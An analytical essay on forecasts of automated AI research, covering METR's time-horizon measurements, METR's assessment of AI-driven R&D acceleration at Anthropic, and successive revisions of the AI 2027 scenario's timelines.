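People who expect an automated researcher within two years mostly extrapolate trends in time horizons and benchmark scores. Their forecasts depend on how accurate those measurements are and on whether AI is already making the trends steeper by helping to build its successors. METR published new evidence on both questions in November 2026.

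### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures how long its tasks take by paying software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts to attempt them, then averaging the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

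The simplest curve of this kind is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / horizon)

On this curve, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. But length explains only part of a task's difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

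The experts are also new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new employee two hours. A colleague who already knows the program would finish it sooner.

METR's original analysis, from March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

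Part of this change comes from the new tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

Another part may come from the scale. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons doubled every 12 weeks between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, rising from about 6 minutes to 60. They then doubled every 16 weeks, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Comparing single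 models is a rough method, but it suggests that the 89-day figure partly reflects the easier stretch and that four months is a safer estimate of the recent trend.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

The choice of trend makes a large difference within a single year. Starting from five hours in November 2025, the three doubling times give these horizons:

| Doubling time | Models it is based on | 50% horizon at the end of 2026 |
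|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | about 20 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | about 40 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | about 110 hours |

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. She started from the slow trend and added a little in case the faster one was real. Just continuing the four-month trend would put the result at the top of her range.

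Seven weeks later, METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, which is roughly where the fastest trend leads.

Cotra was right to revise her forecast, but the result from a single new model is weak evidence for a fourfold change. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is compatible with anything from almost no progress since Opus 4.5 to a thirteenfold increase. She also relied on the fact that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which are precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

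### When the long tasks run out

The interval was so wide because METR had few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours each and nothing longer. On the simple curve above, a model that solves five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. Solving seven gives 37 hours, and solving nine gives 144 hours. A model that solves all ten could have any horizon above 144 hours, because the suite has no harder tasks to set an upper limit. A model with a true horizon of 64 hours would solve each task 80% of the time, so it would have an 11% chance of solving all ten by luck and appearing to have no upper limit.

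The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that METR rated at eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are double the true lengths, the time horizons that depend on them are also double what they should be.

In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite. Cotra's median of 24 hours and nearly all of her range were above that limit, so nobody could have scored her forecast properly with the tasks it was about.

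METR tries to solve this problem in its update of 20 November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

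Longer tasks let tests measure higher levels of ability, but timing people on them is expensive. Having three people complete each of twenty month-long tasks would take a total of five years of paid work, so the estimates will have to rely even more on guesses about how long tasks take.

Length also becomes a worse measure of difficulty as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people can split most month-long projects into smaller pieces. She compares such projects to a school test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size. She doubts that this fully works, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

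The results on open-ended tasks were less impressive. Models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a test that reveals something new is a large part of an AI researcher's job, so this failure is fairly direct evidence that models lack an important ability. Newsroom America doesn't report the number of designs, and twenty failures would be much stronger evidence than three.

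### An acceleration that began in 2024

Progress has also sped up on measures other than time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale; METR's time horizons; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index based on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

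Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, perhaps because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers don't train models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

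The measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The acceleration also doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development, because it came from a new training method at a time when AI agents were too weak to do much of the research themselves.

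### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for more direct evidence inside Anthropic, where it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. For *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

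The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic trains its models less specifically for benchmarks than its competitors do. METR concluded that the pace had probably about doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

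Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). If the pace is actually 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

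Readers can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers. METR's staff had seen that evidence and had no stake in a high figure, so their guess deserves more weight than an outsider's. But they wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way as METR.

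In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but Anthropic's policy treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress once the factor reaches 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

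The assessment surprised many forecasters, and some moved their dates earlier because of it. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

One way to check whether METR's estimate is plausible is to work out how much AI would have to help each researcher. If AI doubles what a laboratory's researchers can do while its computing power stays the same, they have twice as many ideas to test but half as much computing time for each experiment. Labour has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so the researchers would improve algorithms 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast.

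Models also improve because companies use more computing power to train them, and faster researchers don't add any. If half of the earlier progress came from algorithms and half from larger training runs, the overall acceleration is:

0.5 × 1.46 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.23

An uplift of 2 thus speeds up progress by only about 23%. For progress to double in pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. This requires an uplift of 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4. Kwa's version of the calculation required a lower uplift, 3.5, because it left out training runs.

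Cotra (2026) makes the same argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, with slightly different numbers, and gets an uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises it to about 10 because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more to maintain the new pace. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less than an uplift of 10, because they would spend much of their time coordinating.

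Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But such reports have been unreliable. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an earlier figure of 4 from the company, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely to be true if it meant that AI was as valuable as having employees do everything four times as fast.

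Kwa's estimate of 2.83 for spring 2026 is also far below 10. With the assumptions in the example above, it gives an overall acceleration of about 1.4. Uplift may have risen quickly since spring, as Anthropic's internal models improved. If it hasn't, AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

A controlled experiment is a better way to measure uplift than a survey. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a language-model training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

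Everyone did the same task, so the result isn't skewed by people switching to work that AI makes easy. However, it compares two models and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with having no AI. A computer can also score the task immediately, and the speed-up for choosing a research question could be much smaller.

### How much of the acceleration comes from computing power

METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing power for research. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run a company runs many experiments, produces artificial training data and trains models it never releases.

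Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this research computing accounts for much of what METR credited to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If researchers' output and research computing both double, research goes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. Dividing the credit by the exponents gives AI 55% and computing 45%. METR's 80% then splits into 44% for AI and 36% for computing, with the other 20% still due to other causes.

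Some of METR's interviews support him. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his argument, quotes one researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

Tadepalli inferred the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives rather than from figures. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving customers. If spending was already growing about as fast before October 2025, its growth can't by itself explain a change of pace after that date. For extra computing to be the explanation, research computing must have grown faster than before, and the total doesn't show whether it did.

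Tadepalli's 55–45 split also depends on the price of computing, which it assumes stays constant as Anthropic buys more. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company buys fewer and AI deserves more of the credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculated that AI's share would reach METR's 80% only if the price of additional computing rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "due to AI" has two meanings. If Anthropic bought the extra computing only because AI had made it more useful, then most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI, even if AI directly contributed less than half of it.

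For a forecast, the direct contribution is more important, because computing power is expensive and takes time to build. If uplift quadruples, research goes four times as fast if research computing also quadruples, but only 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast if research computing stays the same. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli replies that this is true only because Anthropic can keep buying computing power.

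Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much research AI performs and how they allocate computing power. Regular figures going back to early 2025 would show whether the computing power used for research grew faster after October 2025.

### A delayed effect of reasoning models

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts begun in 2024, offers a different explanation, in which AI agents contributed little. It points out that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's kept their old pace. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even in public scores. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI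 did.

This would explain why each company had one doubling at a different time, and would also help explain why METR got only 1.4 when it included all developers. It fits METR's view that other causes contributed in late 2025. But METR distinguishes what started Anthropic's acceleration from what sustains it now, and its reasons for crediting AI with most of what sustains it are among the redacted evidence.

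If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should stay at the new level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is now driving the research, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, and other companies that rely on AI agents should speed up too.

### Google DeepMind's contrary evidence

Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in October. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more computing power and organisational investment.

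However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements may be compatible. A company that used to release two models a year, each seven points better than the last, might now release four that each improve by three and a half. Its releases would come twice as fast, but its models would improve at the same pace. AI might also have begun to help more since October. But without new figures, the capability index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and it is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's acceleration applies to the whole industry, although Google DeepMind's agents may just be less useful than Anthropic's.

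Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He compared the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at each company with the length he derived from the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark-based length was 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the internal figure for Google.

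Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and METR has also found that AI does worse on messy tasks. But Naam's ratios could exaggerate the gap if some of the tasks that staff give to AI are impossible, an objection he discusses. If 15% are impossible, AI must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon four times shorter on the simple curve above. If 19% are impossible, the horizon is 20 times shorter, and at 20% or more there is no 80% horizon. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore make a capable system look very limited, so 50% horizons from inside the companies would be a fairer comparison.

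### How much of the data comes from one source

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to build a forecast from public records but found them inadequate. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Many forecasts assume that horizons grow with the computing power used for training, but only seven of the systems had public figures for both. Developers had stopped disclosing training computation for most closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in his sample, and METR had not measured any of the open ones.

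Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings, or a factor of 2.3, on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without correcting for this will see an acceleration of about 20% that comes entirely from the change of tasks. The correction is uncertain because it rests on only seven models, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 doubling, which would mean almost no change, to 1.4.

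Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's horizon measurements. Costa's sample isn't exhaustive, but his concern applies to several of the forecasts and analyses above. Cotra forecast METR's horizons, Fithian reanalysed them and Epoch AI used them as one of its four measures. If METR has misjudged the length of its long tasks, all three share the error. The estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is partly independent because it comes from the company's own index. But that index is also made up of benchmarks, and outsiders can't see the results for the unreleased models that raised it.

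## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' revisions

METR's assessment of Anthropic had an immediate effect on the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Five days after the assessment was published, all of the group's forecasters thought that AI able to replace a company's research staff would probably arrive in 2027. The group first described such a year in its April 2025 scenario, AI 2027. It then moved its forecast dates later, but in 2026 it moved them earlier three times.

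### A story about the most likely path

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI assistants that can order a meal or edit a spreadsheet appear but often fail, while coding agents begin to change programmers' work. In early 2026 AI automates much coding, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. In early 2027 AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding. It then speeds up the research that produces its successors, and by the end of the year it is far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. The story has two endings, one in which the companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

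The group dates the stages of this process by milestones:

- A superhuman coder does as much programming as a company could if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.
- An Automated Coder is AI for which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group adopted this slightly easier milestone in December 2025.
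- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) makes the human researchers dispensable too. It needs research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, equal to that of the best human researcher.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work.

A SAR would reach the strong innovator milestone within AI research. A TED-AI could do all the work of a company that needs no physical labour, so it would have the ability that the strong organisation milestone requires.

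The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about the authors' forecasts. They considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

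A forecast's mode, or most likely year, can be well before its median because possible delays are much longer than possible time savings. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, with the rest later, her mode is 2027 but her median is in 2029. She also thinks 2027 is 80% likely to be wrong.

The way the authors wrote the scenario may have shortened its timeline further. They wrote one period, asked what would happen next, continued to the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. If a process has five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year, a writer who always picks the likelier option will have it finish in 15 months. But the chance that all five steps go quickly is only 0.6^5, or 8%, and the most likely total is 33 months, with two slow steps. The authors said that 2027 was their most likely year overall,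 so the effect was probably small here, but it is a general problem with scenarios.

### How events compared with the scenario

Unlike most forecasts, AI 2027 contains many numbers that could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by pace, where 100% means a quantity was on schedule and 50% means it was moving half as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
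|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |

The score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, started at 72% and rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on schedule.

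The headline pace of 65% depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The group had dropped old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and this may explain some of the increase because the SWE-Bench prediction had one of the slowest paces.

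In the scenario, AI takes over coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 21/0.65, or 32 months, and happen at the end of 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% figure gave too early a date, because computing power and research staff would probably grow more slowly in later years. Correcting for this moved full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028, and superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

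The uplift AI gives to research was well behind the scenario's schedule. The authors had lowered their estimate of the uplift in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of 2025 was no higher than their original estimate for the start of the scenario. This should count for more than the revenue figure, because everything in the scenario's 2027 section depends on uplift.

The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate than those for 2025. The Chinese government does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that the scenario gave OpenBrain. The scenario was closer on China's lag, which it put at about six months. In August the group measured a gap of about seven months.

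### From a time horizon to a date

The group's dates come from both a mathematical model and judgement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The forecaster fits a curve relating effective compute to METR's time horizons, then chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The curve gives the effective compute needed to reach that horizon, and the model projects when a company will have that much.

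Projected progress accelerates because AI's help with coding makes the algorithms improve faster, but limits on chips, money and staff slow it. After the Automated Coder, the date of the SAR depends mainly on how good AI's research taste already is, how fast it improves and how long researchers have to wait for experiments. The group runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a probability distribution.

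The choice of required horizon is largely a guess. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his from three years to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The longest 80% horizon was then about 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon would therefore take 12 doublings, or until autumn 2031 at 5.5 months each, while reaching a one-year horizon would take 10.4 doublings, or until autumn 2029 at 4 months each. His own median was more than a year earlier than this calculation gives, both before and after the change, because his model also assumes that AI speeds up research and that the doublings get easier.

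The best-known criticism of the 2025 version concerned its assumption that doublings get easier. Its main curve was superexponential, meaning that each doubling took less time than the one before. The blogger titotal, who also prompted the Forecasting Research Institute to correct a survey result, objected that such a curve fitted the earlier time horizons badly and that the early date resulted mostly from the curve's shape.

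If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. Raising the target from ten doublings to twenty makes it about a thousand times harder but delays the forecast date by only 11 months, compared with 50 months if every doubling took 5 months. The forecast therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is today or what level it has to reach.

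The authors justify the curve by arguing that an AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually shoot upwards. One reader objected that the horizon could grow from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000 without becoming infinite. The AI Futures Project replied that exponential trends are much more common in general, but defended the steeper curve for this measure. The argument is reasonable about the distant future, but it gives little reason to expect the trend to bend upwards in the next two years rather than the next twenty.

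The authors first replied to titotal that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that the objections would not move their overall median much. One of them later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly. They found that a graph they had shared with the scenario did not show a trajectory their model had produced. By early 2026, 80% time horizons had grown at 104% of the pace of a trajectory the model produced, but at 66% of the pace of the curve on the graph.

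The new model of December 2025 moved the predicted date of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's middle value for each quantity. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before it automates coding. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug in its code overstated how much intermediate AI would help. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, one from slower growth in computing and staff, and one from new values for other quantities. Only 0.6 of a year came from time horizons growing more slowly than the authors had expected.

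### The sequence of revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts four times in 20 months.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, for rapid self-improvement by AI | 2030, for a superhuman coder | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, for an Automated Coder | 2032, for an Automated Coder | Corrections to the model |
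| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR, probably in 2027 | SAR, probably in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change to faster progress in coding agents than they had expected. They also cited Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose annualised revenue exceeded $2.5 billion nine months after its release. They adopted a shorter doubling time partly because METR's new set of tasks gave a steeper trend, but part of that steepening came from the change of tasks rather than from better models.

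The authors called the August change small, although it moved Kokotajlo's median about seven months earlier in four and a half months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Brendan Halstead's were January 2027 and January 2050, with a median of January 2029.

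The last row of the table shows the largest revision, because a SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland had expected an Automated Coder only in 2030, but less than three months later he thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

### Extrapolating uplift

In August the authors gave most weight to a method that does not need a guess about time horizons. It extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading company. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the amount of help is the uplift minus one, and the authors assume that this amount doubles at a fixed interval. The waiting time is then:

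months until an Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each this is about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. With the other two numbers unchanged, the date moves by more than two years across plausible doubling times:

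| Doubling time | Reason for choosing it | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Surveys of Anthropic's staff, uncorrected | May 2027 |
| 3.5 months | The same surveys, corrected for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| 5 months | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 8 months | A slower trend, for comparison | June 2029 |

The shortest doubling time, two months, comes from two survey results, which put uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and at 4 with one from spring 2026. The amount of help, measured as uplift minus one, rose twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the first was a median among staff whom Anthropic had selected for heavy use of its coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. If the true second figure was 2, the amount of help rose fourfold and the doubling time was three and a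 half months.

The starting value is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower limit for current uplift was 1.04. It came from a METR study that probably understates the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 takes nearly nine doublings, which moves the date from May 2028 to about the end of April 2030.

The full model gave similar dates for an Automated Coder whether the authors calibrated it by uplift, time horizons or AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a weak one because all three versions share the same forecasts of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up research. The authors also chose the inputs, and acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before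 choosing them, but Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift method before he set his own numbers.

### The November forecast

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the capability score that METR studied at Anthropic rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues inferred from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas less than three months earlier they had judged it to be well behind.

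In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The expected growth in uplift was too small to make this likely. With an uplift of 2 in August and a doubling time of five months, uplift should have reached about 2.5 by November. If half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, Greenblatt's formula gives an acceleration of 0.5 × uplift^0.55 + 0.5. An uplift of 2.5 would then give an acceleration of only about 1.3, even if all research work had sped up as much as coding. An acceleration of 1.7 would require an uplift of about 4.9.

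The authors looked for the fault in both their chosen values and the model's structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace was only 1.3 times its old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, and the August model would not have needed correcting.

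Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get a new date for the SAR:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
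| Apply a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the existing model many times and discards every run that doesn't match METR's result. Very few runs match, so those that remain are unusual. In a typical remaining run, AI's research taste already equals a median human researcher's in September 2026. When the authors also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most runs that matched only the November figure.

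The evidence for such a high level of research taste is mixed. The group's August post mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research choices that a computer could check. But when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. An AI could choose well between experiments with a clear score and still be poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

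The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They named METR's evidence as the largest single influence, though they weighed other evidence too. By comparison, Davidson's prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI in 2027. AI that replaces only AI researchers is easier to achieve than AGI, but raising a prior of that size above 50% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 300 to 1.

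The more other people trust the 1.7 figure, the more the forecast should move them. Someone might give a SAR a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 if the figure is right and a 20% chance if it is much too high. Her overall forecast would then be 53% if she is 60% confident in the figure, and 37% if she is 30% confident.

### Critics of the November forecast

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the change was in the right direction but much of it was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

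Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind. He argues that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, and he also doubts that the uplift is large enough to account for it. He used an uplift of 7 in an earlier calculation, but now points out that a company with that much uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. He doubts Anthropic's researchers would accept this.

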